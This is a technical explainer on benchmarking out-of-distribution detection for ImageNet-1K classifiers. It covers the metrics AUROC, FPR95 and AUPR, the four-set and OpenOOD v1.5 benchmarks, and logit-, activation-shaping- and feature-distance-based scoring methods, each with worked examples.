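# Benchmarking out-of-distribution detection on ImageNet-1K

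## What does out-of-distribution detection on ImageNet-1K measure?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs of a kind that was absent from a machine-learning model's training data. For image classifiers, the usual large-scale test builds on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes that include dog breeds, birds, vehicles, musical instruments and kitchen tools. A classifier trained on it assigns one of those 1,000 labels to every image, even one that fits none of them. For example, ImageNet-1K has no giraffe class, so the classifier will label a photograph of a giraffe as a hartebeest, a zebra or something else, and it may give that label a high probability.

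An out-of-distribution detector gives each image a score and rejects the image if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021) classifies an image x as in-distribution if S(x) ≥ γ and as out-of-distribution if S(x) < γ, where S is the scoring function and γ is a threshold that lets most in-distribution images pass, typically 95%. *MOS* also introduced the four outlier collections that many later papers test on, the four-set benchmark. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the other standard test, the OpenOOD benchmark. It reverses the sign of the score, so a high score marks a likely outlier. The sign doesn't affect the results, and below, a high score always means "more like the training classes".

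Most scores are computed from the classifier's features, its logits, or both. The features are a vector of numbers from the network's second-to-last layer (2,048 of them in a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network) that roughly describes the picture. One number might rise with fur and another with wheels, though real features are seldom so easy to interpret. The last layer turns the features into logits, one raw score per class, such as 5 for golden retriever, 2 for Labrador and −1 for teapot. The softmax formula converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum over all classes. If those three classes were the only ones, the probabilities would be 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%. Apart from rounding, the probabilities always add up to 100%, so even for a picture of a giraffe, which is not one of its classes, the classifier must divide the full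 100% among the classes it has.

Out-of-distribution detection on ImageNet-1K is difficult partly because there are so many classes. Huang and Li trained one type of network on random subsets of the ImageNet classes, with 700 images per class, and used a simple detector that scores each image by its highest softmax probability. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the detector wrongly accepted 17.34% of outliers with 50 classes and 76.94% with all 1,000. Results on small datasets such as CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, are therefore a poor guide to results on ImageNet.

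### What makes an image an outlier

An in-distribution (ID) image shows an object from one of the classifier's training classes, such as a golden retriever. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image, or outlier, shows no object from any of these classes. Changing the object from a retriever to a giraffe is a semantic shift if giraffes are not a training class. A covariate shift changes how the image looks but not its class, as when the same retriever appears out of focus or as a cartoon. Zhang and colleagues hold that a detector should accept a blurry image of a dog because it still shows a dog.

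They also give a formal definition, having found none in earlier work. It treats an image and its correct label as a single draw from a probability distribution. A distribution is out-of-distribution relative to a reference distribution if, for any share below 100%, some region contains more than that share of its probability and practically none of the reference distribution's. In other words, the two must not overlap. Giraffe photographs labeled "giraffe" count as out-of-distribution because ImageNet-1K gives such pairs zero probability. A collection in which one picture in a hundred is an ordinary photograph of a golden retriever does not count, because those photographs overlap with ImageNet-1K.

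In practice, the benchmark classifies images as ID or OOD by their labels, so cartoon dogs count as ID. Read literally, though, the definition would make a collection of only cartoon dogs OOD, because such images have almost no probability under the distribution of ImageNet's photographs.

Zhang and colleagues describe an ideal system as one that first decides whether an image belongs to a known class and, if it does, names the right one. Detection scores measure only the first step. The ResNet-50 in their benchmark labels 76.18% of ImageNet test images correctly. The remaining 24% are still ID images that a good detector should accept, so a detector could score perfectly even though the classifier mislabels them.

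### AUROC

The main metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn ID image gets a higher score than a randomly drawn outlier. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random scores give 50%.

Suppose a detector gives four ID images the scores 9, 7, 6 and 3, and three outliers the scores 8, 4 and 2. There are twelve pairs of one ID image and one outlier. The 9 is higher than all three outlier scores, the 7 and the 6 are each higher than two, and the 3 is higher than only the 2. The ID image has the higher score in 8 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 66.7%.

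The name comes from another route to the same number. Lower the threshold step by step and record what gets through:

| Accept scores of at least | ID images accepted | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| 8 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| 7 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| 6 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |

Plotting the share of ID images accepted against the share of outliers accepted gives a staircase. Its height is 1/4 over the first third of the horizontal axis, 3/4 over the middle third and 1 over the last third. The area under it is two thirds, or 66.7% again.

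AUROC falls when the ID test images include covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues tested this with what they call full-spectrum detection, which keeps the same outliers but adds three collections to the ID side: corrupted ImageNet images, ImageNet classes in other artistic styles, and a fresh sample of photographs for the same 1,000 classes. For a ResNet-50 with the highest softmax probability as its score, AUROC on the harder outlier sets dropped from 76.02% to 60.79%, and most other detectors also lost more than ten points. These detectors respond to changes in style as well as content, so a high AUROC in the standard test may be partly due to outliers that simply look different from ImageNet photographs.

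AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the 9 in the example to 900 would not affect it. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, consider this a defect. They simulated the scores of models, two of which separate ID images from outliers perfectly and so have an AUROC of 100%. One leaves a wide gap between the groups, but with the other, a small error in placing the threshold causes many mistakes. Their alternative metric averages the two error rates over every threshold from 0 to 1, and lower is better. It gives the first model 5.2% and the second 42.7%.

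The paper acknowledges that rescaling the scores changes the new metric's value even if their order stays the same. With the threshold moved to match, this rescaling changes none of the detector's decisions. The new metric therefore partly measures the scale on which a detector reports its scores.

### The two meanings of FPR95

Anyone who deploys a detector has to choose one threshold, and FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold. It is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, so lower is better. However, papers differ on whether "positive" means in-distribution or out-of-distribution.

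If ID images are the positives, FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. If outliers are the positives, FPR95 is the share of ID images rejected at the threshold that rejects 95% of outliers. For the seven scores above, FPR95 differs between the two definitions. There are too few images to hit 95% exactly, so this example uses 100%. Accepting every ID image requires a threshold of 3, which also accepts the outliers at 8 and 4, or 67% of the three outliers. Rejecting every outlier requires a threshold just above 8, which also rejects three of the four ID images, or 75%.

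Swapping the groups does nothing to AUROC. The same twelve pairs remain, with the same winners, whichever side carries the name "positive".

Huang and Li treat ID images as positive, as do the four-set papers that build on their work and the first version of OpenOOD (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022). OpenOOD v1.5 reversed this convention. Zhang and colleagues count outliers as positive because, they say, machine learning usually calls the anomaly the positive case and Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2017 paper, which set the field's baseline, did the same. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, however, list the 2017 paper among the works that count ID images as positive. Because of the reversal, FPR95 as defined in OpenOOD v1.5 is a different quantity from FPR95 in the four-set papers, and the figures are not directly comparable.

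The inconsistency extends beyond these two benchmarks. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) names the two versions FPR95-ID and FPR95-OOD, and criticizes papers for citing one another while switching between them without saying so. Papers from May 2026 still differ. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts accepted outliers, while *What Information Matters?* (2026), which deals with graph data, counts rejected ID samples. Software libraries also differ in which class they label positive. It is outliers in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* and ID images in the detectors library.

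The ranking of two detectors can depend on whether the threshold is set to catch 95% of outliers or to accept 95% of ID images. Two of the models that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated have the same AUROC, 84.68%. When the threshold catches 95% of outliers, the first model rejects 60.8% of ID images and the second rejects 46.3%, so the second looks better. When the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, the first misses 46.5% of outliers and the second misses 80.1%, so the first looks better. These score distributions are simulated, and real detectors may differ less, but the metric doesn't rule out such a reversal.

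One practical argument for the ID-positive version is that its threshold depends only on ID images, which the developer has, so it stays the same for every outlier set. In the outlier-positive version, the threshold changes with the outlier set, and a developer cannot know in advance which outliers will appear. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues similarly recommend setting one threshold, using either ID data or outliers kept out of the final test, and applying it to every outlier set. The outlier-positive version is still useful to someone who must catch nearly every outlier and wants to know how many ID images would be wrongly rejected as a result.

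*Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) describes the more common reading as the conventional framework. Unless otherwise specified, FPR95 therefore means the share of outliers a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

### AUPR and the mix of images

A third metric, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), averages precision over all levels of recall. At a given threshold, precision is the share of the detector's picks that are positives, and recall is the share of all positives that the detector picks out.

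With ID images as the positives, AUPR can be computed by ranking the seven example scores from highest to lowest and averaging the precision at each ID image. The first ID image, at 9, has a precision of 1/1. The second, at 7, ranks below the outlier at 8, so its precision is 2/3. The third and fourth have precisions of 3/4 and 4/6, which gives an AUPR of 77.1%. If each outlier appears ten times instead of once, the test set has thirty outliers. The detector and its AUROC of 66.7% stay the same, but the four precisions become 1/1, 2/12, 3/13 and 4/24, and AUPR drops to 39.1%.

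The AUPR of random guessing depends on the ratio of positives to negatives. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested this with 100 runs of random predictions at each of a range of ratios, from 99 positives per negative to 1 positive per 99 negatives. Average AUROC stayed at about 0.5 throughout, while average AUPR rose roughly in line with the share of positives. The OpenOOD benchmark compares 45,000 ImageNet images with each outlier set in turn, including NINCO, which has 5,879 images, and SSB-hard, which has 49,000. With ID images as the positives, a detector that guesses at random gets an AUPR of about 88% on NINCO and 48% on SSB-hard. With outliers as the positives, the figures are about 12% and 52%. An AUPR of 85% could therefore be excellent or worse than guessing, depending on the outlier set and on which class counts as positive.

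In the same random-prediction experiment, AUROC varied widely between runs, and a lucky run could reach about 0.75. Variation this large arises when one of the two groups is very small. With 45,000 ID images and 5,879 outliers, a random detector's AUROC has a standard deviation of only about 0.4 percentage points, so this weakness is minor for ImageNet.

Researchers report AUPR because, as *What Information Matters?* points out, AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when outliers are rare. For example, a detector might accept 95% of ID images and 40% of outliers. Among 10,000 images with 100 outliers, it would flag 60 outliers and 495 ID images, so only about one flag in nine would be correct. If half the images were outliers, 92% of its flags would be correct, but its AUROC and FPR95 would be the same.

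AUPR does capture the difference, but only for the test set's mix of familiar and unfamiliar images. The 45,000 to 5,879 split depends on how many images NINCO's builders collected and is unrelated to how often a deployed classifier encounters an unfamiliar object. A user who can estimate that frequency is better off calculating precision directly from the two error rates, as above. Huang and Li put their AUPR results in an appendix, and Zhang and colleagues base their main comparisons on AUROC.

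## Which images make up the benchmarks?

AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR all depend on which outliers the test contains. Before 2021, most papers used small images. Typical in-distribution datasets were MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Some of these tests became too easy. Yang and colleagues point out in the first version of OpenOOD that detectors score above 99% on some of them, so a gain from 99.2% to 99.4% no longer means much.

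Huang and Li moved the test to ImageNet-1K, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100. Their networks take 480-by-480-pixel images, which have 225 times as many pixels as CIFAR images. A few researchers had already used ImageNet. One group had trained classifiers on half of its classes and used the other half as outliers, but that design requires a new classifier for every test. If the outliers come from other datasets, researchers can test an existing ImageNet-1K classifier.

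### How the number of classes affects detection

Huang and Li argued for a larger benchmark with an experiment that varied the number of classes. They tested a ResNetv2-101, a 101-layer convolutional network, at ten class counts (50, 200, 300 and so on up to 1,000). With the highest softmax probability as the detection score, FPR95 rose from 17.34% at 50 classes to 76.94% at 1,000. On plant photographs from iNaturalist, one of their four outlier collections, it rose from 21.02% to 63.36%.

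Every class kept its 700 images, so a shortage of examples per class can't explain the increase. In a second version of the experiment, Huang and Li added such a shortage by fixing the whole training set at 35,000 images, which leaves 700 per class with 50 classes but only 35 with 1,000. FPR95 on the plants then rose by 56.74 points, compared with 42.34 in the first version. On scene photographs from Places, it rose from 14.45% to 88.02%.

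A likely reason for the increase is that similar classes share the probability. ImageNet-1K has more than 100 dog breeds, so a clear photograph of a husky might get 50% for husky and 45% for malamute. Many outliers also have a top probability of 50% or more. A random set of 50 classes would seldom include another class so similar to husky.

The size of the effect depends on the detector. Huang and Li's own method, MOS, sorts the classes into eight broad groups, such as animals and artifacts, and checks whether an image fits any of them. In the first version of the experiment, its FPR95 on the plants rose by only 4.76 points.

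The 50-class result may also overstate how well a network trained on only 50 classes would do. Huang and Li write that all their experiments start from a backbone already trained on ImageNet-1K, and that their main experiments retrain only the last layer. If the class-count experiment also retrained only the last layer, the 50-class classifier had features learned from all 1,000 classes. Without those features, it might do worse than 17.34%, and the gap between small and large class counts would then be narrower.

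### The four-set benchmark

Huang and Li took their outliers from four public image collections and published the names of the categories they chose. The in-distribution images are ImageNet's validation images, which the classifier did not see in training.

The first collection, iNaturalist, has 859,000 photographs of more than 5,000 species of plants and animals. Huang and Li hand-picked 110 plant species that are not ImageNet-1K classes and randomly selected 10,000 images of them, an average of about 91 per species. The list uses Latin names and includes avocado, radish, raspberry, poison oak and a red seaweed, *Chondracanthus exasperatus*.

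The paper doesn't explain why it uses only plants. ImageNet-1K has roughly 400 animal classes and very few flowers, so unfamiliar birds or insects would have looked much more like the training images than plants do.

SUN is a database of 130,519 scene images in 397 categories. Some of the categories also occur in ImageNet-1K, so Huang and Li selected 50 that do not and again drew 10,000 images at random. They describe the 50 as nature-related. Most are natural scenes such as badlands, creeks, icebergs and rainforests, but a few are man-made places such as catacombs, urban canals and putting greens.

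Places365 is another scene collection, and its 365 categories largely overlap with SUN's. Huang and Li used the same procedure to select 50 categories and 10,000 images from it. Excluding categories was necessary for both collections because ImageNet-1K also has landscape classes, such as cliff, lakeside, seashore and volcano. Some photographs in these sets still contain ImageNet objects, because choosing categories by name doesn't filter out individual photographs.

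The fourth collection, Textures, has close-up images of 47 patterns, such as striped, dotted and woven, with 120 images of each and 5,640 in total. It is the only one of the four that Huang and Li used in full, although two of its patterns, honeycombed and cobwebbed, correspond to the ImageNet classes honeycomb and spider web.

In the same year, *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) tested a new detector on the same four subsets, as did many later papers. Most of these papers summarize their results as a plain average over the four.

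### SUN and Places overlap

The published category lists for SUN and Places share 38 of their 50 names, including bamboo forest, corn field, iceberg, rice paddy, ski slope and topiary garden. The true overlap is slightly larger because SUN divides waterfalls into three types while Places has a single waterfall category. Most of the other SUN categories are similar scenes, such as bayou, fishpond and vineyard. Categories listed only for Places include glacier, lagoon and tundra.

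The SUN and Places photographs come from different databases, but each detector performs nearly the same on both. Huang and Li compared six detectors whose AUROC on SUN ranged from 65.20% to 92.01%, and each scored 0.7 to 4.0 points higher on SUN than on Places. Scores differ far more between other pairs of sets. One of the six, the Mahalanobis detector, had an AUROC of 46.33% on iNaturalist and 72.10% on Textures.

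A plain average over the four sets therefore gives half its weight to similar outdoor scenes, and a quarter each to plants and textures. This can change the size of a reported improvement. In Huang and Li's main comparison, MOS had an average FPR95 of 39.97%, 14.33 points lower than KL Matching, the best earlier detector. Its lead was largest on the scene sets, at 26.89 points on SUN and 23.07 on Places, but it was about 11 points worse than KL Matching on Textures. If SUN and Places counted as one set, the averages would be 38.3% for MOS and 49.0% for KL Matching, and the lead would shrink to 10.8 points.

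The double counting doesn't always matter this much. In the paper by Huang, Geng and Li, the new detector led the best earlier one by 16.33 points on the plain average, and merging the scene sets would change that lead to 16.6. Without the four separate results, a reader can't tell how much the double counting matters, and it is hard to know whether a new method is better in general or only on landscapes.

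"Places" also doesn't always mean Huang and Li's 50 categories. In *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues (2023) note that an earlier paper on large-scale detection used Places365 as the outlier set for ImageNet-1K without selecting categories, and they find it unclear why Huang and Li made a selection. One good reason is that the full collection includes bakeries, libraries and churches, which are all ImageNet-1K classes. A test on the full collection counts an error when a detector correctly accepts a photograph of a church. Results on the two sets are therefore not comparable, though tables may label both "Places".

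Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues themselves used the selected version. They added outlier sets of spiders, micro-organisms and other living things, bringing the total to 14, so the two scene sets make up only a seventh of their average.

### The OpenOOD benchmark

Papers also differed in which collections they used. Yang and colleagues, who built the first version of OpenOOD in 2022, complained that some papers report results only on the datasets where their method does well. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues charted the test settings of more than 100 papers from the main machine-learning and computer-vision conferences and found no consistent pattern. Both versions were meant to get researchers to test on the same images with the same code.

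The first version grouped its outlier sets by the type of shift. Near outliers differed from the ID images only in what they showed, while far outliers also had an obviously different look. For ImageNet-1K, the near group had four sets:

- 10,000 images from Species, a collection of plants, animals and other organisms
- the 10,000 iNaturalist plants
- ImageNet-O, with 2,000 images
- OpenImage-O, with about 17,000 photographs from the large Open Images collection

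The far group had Textures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs). MNIST and SVHN are very easy to tell apart from ImageNet photographs.

Version 1.5 changed both the sets and how they were grouped. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which content is near to a collection as varied as ImageNet-1K, so they ran the detectors first and grouped the sets by how difficult they were to detect. This moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O from the near group to the far group.

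Version 1.5 has two near sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 images, 50 from each of 980 categories in ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K. According to the documentation in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.openood*, it is the hard split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Its builders selected the images by hand because they had found ImageNet objects in earlier outlier sets.

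The far group consists of iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. OpenOOD's project page lists the same five sets, and its evaluation code downloads them automatically.

The headline AUROC for each group is a plain average of the AUROCs on its sets. SSB-hard has more than eight times as many images as NINCO, but the two sets count equally, so each NINCO image affects the near score about eight times as much as each SSB-hard image.

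For in-distribution data, Zhang and colleagues divided ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into 45,000 for testing and 5,000 for choosing a detector's settings. They left the training images unchanged so that researchers can test any existing ImageNet-1K classifier. They also held out 1,763 images from OpenImage-O as validation outliers for choosing settings. Tuning therefore uses images from the same source as one of the far sets, but none from either near set.

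Some methods also train the classifier on examples of outliers. OpenOOD provides no training outliers for ImageNet-1K because, Zhang and colleagues say, it is difficult to find images whose classes don't overlap with the test outliers. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes appeared in both the training and the test outliers, which turned the task into ordinary supervised classification. Version 1.5 supports training with outliers on ImageNet-200, a smaller benchmark that uses 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes as ID and the other 800 as training outliers. Its test outliers are the same as for ImageNet-1K.

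Another way to control difficulty is to build a new outlier set for every classifier. Zhang and colleagues discuss a 2023 method that scores nearly all of ImageNet-21K with a particular classifier and detector, then groups the images from easy to hard. They object that this takes a lot of computation and that the resulting test is specific to that classifier and detector. OpenOOD's near and far groups also depend on which detectors Zhang and colleagues ran, but everyone uses the same images.

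### Why OpenOOD leaves out SUN and Places

The published description of OpenOOD v1.5 gives no reason for leaving out SUN and Places, but an earlier version of the paper contains evidence about Places. In that version, Zhang and colleagues compared AUROC on six full outlier sets with AUROC on small subsets of images that people had checked for ImageNet objects. For a detector that scores images by their highest logit, AUROC rose from 84.05% on the full Places set to 90.10% on the checked images, but only from 91.17% to 91.37% on iNaturalist. Places and Species had by far the largest differences among the six sets, and they are the two that the benchmark omits. Zhang and colleagues wrote that these results supported their choice of sets.

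The checked subset of Places has only 153 images, so its mix of scenes may differ from that of the full 10,000, and this difference could account for part of the six-point rise. The comparison did not include SUN. SUN shares many categories with Places, so it probably has similar problems, but Zhang and colleagues don't say so.

| Image set | Content | Images | Four-set benchmark | OpenOOD v1.5 |
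|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K validation | 1,000 training classes | 50,000 | ID test | 45,000 ID test, 5,000 ID validation |
| iNaturalist | 110 plant species | 10,000 | Outliers | Far outliers |
| SUN | 50 scene categories | 10,000 | Outliers | Not used |
| Places | 50 scene categories | 10,000 | Outliers | Not used |
| Textures | 47 patterns | 5,640 | Outliers | Far outliers (5,160 images) |
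| SSB-hard | 980 ImageNet-21K categories | 49,000 | Not used | Near outliers |
| NINCO | 64 classes | 5,879 | Not used | Near outliers |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs | 17,632 | Not used | 15,869 far outliers, 1,763 validation outliers |

Both benchmarks include iNaturalist and Textures, but their versions of Textures differ. The earlier version of the OpenOOD paper lists 5,160 texture images, 480 fewer than the full collection. The difference equals four patterns of 120 images each, presumably ones that resemble ImageNet classes, as honeycombed and cobwebbed do. iNaturalist is the only outlier set with the same number of images in both benchmarks, but comparing results on it still requires AUROC, because the two benchmarks define FPR95 in opposite ways.

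## How does a detector score an image?

AUROC and FPR95 require one score per image, and detectors differ in how they compute it. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) sorts 21 post-hoc detectors into four groups: detectors that use only the logits, that modify the features or the last layer's weights before computing the logits, that compare an image's features with those of the training images, and that combine features with logits. Outside these groups, MOS retrains a standard classifier's last layer, while MCM and NegLabel instead use a model trained on images paired with text. Some formulas below reverse the sign used in the original papers so that familiar images always get the higher scores.

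### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability:

S(x) = max_c p_c, where p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Here f_c is the logit for class c, and the sum runs over all 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, observed that correctly classified images tend to have a higher top probability than misclassified images and outliers. This baseline paper appeared at a conference in 2017 and, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), coined the term "out-of-distribution detection".

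Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the probability is misleading on its own. Their handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. They attribute such high values to the exponential in softmax, which turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. The score can still detect outliers as long as they generally score lower than ID images.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives image A the logits (12, 10, 1) and image B the logits (4, 1, 0). Three common scores then come out as follows:

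| Score | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Maximum logit | 12 | 4 |
| Energy score | 12.13 | 4.07 |

Softmax rates B as more in-distribution than A, but the other two scores rate A as far more in-distribution. A could be a photograph of a husky, with strong evidence for husky and nearly as much for malamute. B has little evidence for any class, but one class has a logit three points higher than the rest. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 8 from each of A's logits gives (4, 2, −7) and the same probabilities.

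The maximum logit score, S(x) = max_c f_c, skips the softmax step. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) because softmax splits the probability between similar classes. If the husky logit is 12, the score stays at 12 even when the malamute logit is almost as high.

The energy score adds up the evidence for all classes:

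S(x) = ln Σ_c exp(f_c)

The name comes from models that assign each input an "energy", which is low for familiar inputs. The score is the negative of that energy. For image A it is ln(e¹² + e¹⁰ + e¹) = 12.13, and for image B it is ln(e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 4.07. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show how it relates to softmax:

ln(maximum softmax probability) = maximum logit − energy score

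For A this gives 12 − 12.13 = −0.13, and e to the power of −0.13 is 0.88. Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID images, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the useful signal. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a top probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a photo of a house number, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

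The energy score and the maximum logit are usually close, because the largest logit dominates the sum in the energy score. With 1,000 classes, the energy score can exceed the maximum logit by at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9. This gap matters when many classes have moderate logits. If all 1,000 logits for an image are 5, its energy score is 11.9. If a second image has one logit of 11 and the rest are 0, its energy score is lower, at 11.0, even though it has a clear top class and the first image doesn't. Maximum logit and softmax both score the second image higher.

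Each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others in proportion to their current probabilities. The correct class usually ends up with the largest logit, so the energy score of training images tends to rise, which is why ID images should have high scores. Liu and colleagues also interpret the score as the logarithm of the image's probability density, up to a constant.

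The classifier alone doesn't justify that interpretation. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy score but not its probabilities or the training loss. Two classifiers could therefore give every image the same probabilities and still rank the images differently by energy. Researchers observe high logits on ID images in trained networks, but the training objective doesn't guarantee them.

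KL matching returns to the probabilities but uses all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues run the classifier on held-out ID images, group the images by predicted class, and average the probabilities within each group. The result is a template d_k for each class k. They then compare a new image's probabilities p with every template:

S(x) = −min_k Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / d_k,i)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when p and the template are identical and grows as they become more different. For example, suppose the husky template is 60% husky, 35% malamute and 5% teapot. A photograph with 55% husky, 40% malamute and 5% teapot has a divergence of 0.006. An image with 55% husky, 5% malamute and 40% teapot has a divergence of 0.69. Both have the same top probability, but huskies are often confused with malamutes and almost never with teapots, so KL matching gives the second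 image a much lower score.

This takes more computation, and Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues point out that the work grows with the square of the number of classes. On ImageNet-1K, comparing 1,000 probabilities with each of 1,000 templates means computing a million terms per image, which is still manageable.

All four logit scores share a weakness. The last layer computes the logits as weighted sums of the features, using weights trained to tell the training classes apart. An outlier with enough zebra-like features gets a high zebra logit, and the logits don't show what is unusual about the image.

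### Changing the features before the last layer

Activation shaping edits an image's features, passes them through the unchanged last layer, and usually computes the energy score from the new logits. The best-known version is ReAct, short for "rectified activations", by Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*. It caps every feature at a constant c:

h̄_i = min(h_i, c)

The cap targets a pattern that Sun and colleagues found in a ResNet-50. On ImageNet images, all 2,048 features have nearly the same average value. On outliers, the averages vary widely and a few features are extremely high, which can produce large logits and a high energy score.

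Suppose, for simplicity, that a class's logit is the sum of four features. An ID image with features 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 1.2 has a logit of 3.6, while an outlier with features 0.1, 3.5, 0 and 0.2 has 3.8. Capping each feature at 1 lowers the ID image's logit to 3.4 and the outlier's to 1.3. Sun and colleagues set the cap, c, at a percentile of the features on ID data. In their ResNet-50, the 90th percentile is about 1.

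Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalization causes the spikes. This step, used in many networks, rescales activations with averages and variances from the training images, and those statistics don't fit outliers. The spikes disappeared when they used statistics from a batch of outliers instead. However, networks with two other kinds of normalization also had irregular features on outliers, so batch normalization can't be the whole explanation.

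They also give a mathematical argument, modeling ID features as a bell curve with negative values set to zero, and outlier features as a more variable curve with a longer upper tail. Capping then lowers the average outlier feature by more than the average ID feature. To extend this result to the logits, they assume that each class's weights have a positive sum. Adding the same constant to every weight can ensure this without changing any probability, but it changes the energy score, which again shows how little the classifier's predictions determine that score.

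ReAct should work best on outliers that trigger a few extreme features. It barely changes the features of an outlier that looks ordinary in its parts, such as an unfamiliar animal with familiar fur and legs. The cap can also remove real evidence from an ID image and change its predicted class. Sun and colleagues note that a user can avoid changing the prediction by taking the label from the original features.

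ASH, short for "activation shaping", removes the small features and keeps the large ones. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, find the p-th percentile of an image's own features and set everything below it to zero. There are three versions:

- ASH-P leaves the remaining features as they are.
- ASH-B sets them all to one value, chosen so that they add up to the original total.
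- ASH-S multiplies them by exp(s1/s2), where s1 is the sum of the features before pruning and s2 is the sum after.

The multiplier in ASH-S is larger when an image's features are more even, because pruning then removes a larger share of the total. Suppose again that a logit is just the sum of the features, and that pruning removes the smaller half:

| | Even features (3.2, 2.8, 2.1, 1.9) | One dominant feature (7, 1.5, 1, 0.5) |
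|---|---|---|
| Original sum | 10 | 10 |
| ASH-P | 6 | 8.5 |
| Multiplier, exp(s1/s2) | 5.29 | 3.24 |
| ASH-S | 31.8 | 27.6 |
| SCALE | 52.9 | 32.4 |

If ID images have even features and outliers have a few dominant ones, as ReAct observed, pruning alone makes outliers look more like ID images, and the multiplier reverses that effect. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) therefore proposes SCALE, which applies the multiplier to all features without pruning. Multiplying every feature by the same number also keeps the classes in the same order, apart from the effect of the last layer's constant terms.

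Djurisic and colleagues found that pruning alone does improve on the plain energy score in real networks. They still did better than plain energy when they replaced the surviving features with random values between 0 and 10, which suggests that much of the signal lies in which features survive.

If outliers have more even features than ID images, they get a larger multiplier, which makes them harder to detect. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that pruning separated the two groups better than scaling on three of four benchmarks, over a broad range of percentiles.

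The same paper reports that the method can fail when features can be negative, as in many vision transformers. For the features 2, 1, −1.5 and −1.4, the total is 0.1 and the larger half (2 and 1) adds up to 3, so the ratio is 0.03 and the multiplier is 1.03. The multiplier then no longer measures how evenly the features are spread.

### Distance from the training images

Feature-distance detectors ignore the logits and measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis detector, which *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced, computes the distance to the nearest class:

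S(x) = −min_c d_c(x), where d_c(x) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here h is the image's feature vector, and μ_c is the average feature vector of the training images in class c. V is a covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary around their class averages and which features vary together. The formula amounts to modeling each class as a bell-shaped distribution with its own center but the same shape as the others.

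Dividing by V gives more weight to distance in directions where training images vary little. Suppose features vary around the class average with a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. An image 3 units from the average in the first direction has a squared distance of (3/2)² = 2.25. An image 1.5 units away in the second direction has a squared distance of (1.5/0.5)² = 9, so the detector scores it as more unusual.

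The classes share one V partly because a covariance matrix estimated from a single class would have no inverse. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but ImageNet has only about 1,200 training images per class. Even with a shared matrix, Hendrycks and colleagues kept getting invalid numbers when they tried the method with 1,000 classes, because the matrices were too close to having no inverse. Huang, Geng and Li suspect that bell-shaped clouds also describe the features less well as the number of classes grows.

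The original method measured the distance at several layers, changed the image's pixels slightly to raise the score, and combined the layers with learned weights. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, note that it learned those weights from both ID images and outliers. Using only the second-to-last layer removes the need to learn weights.

By design, the Mahalanobis detector should flag images with unusual combinations of features, even if one logit is very high. It will miss outliers whose features are close to a class average, and it can reject ordinary in-distribution images with an odd background or composition.

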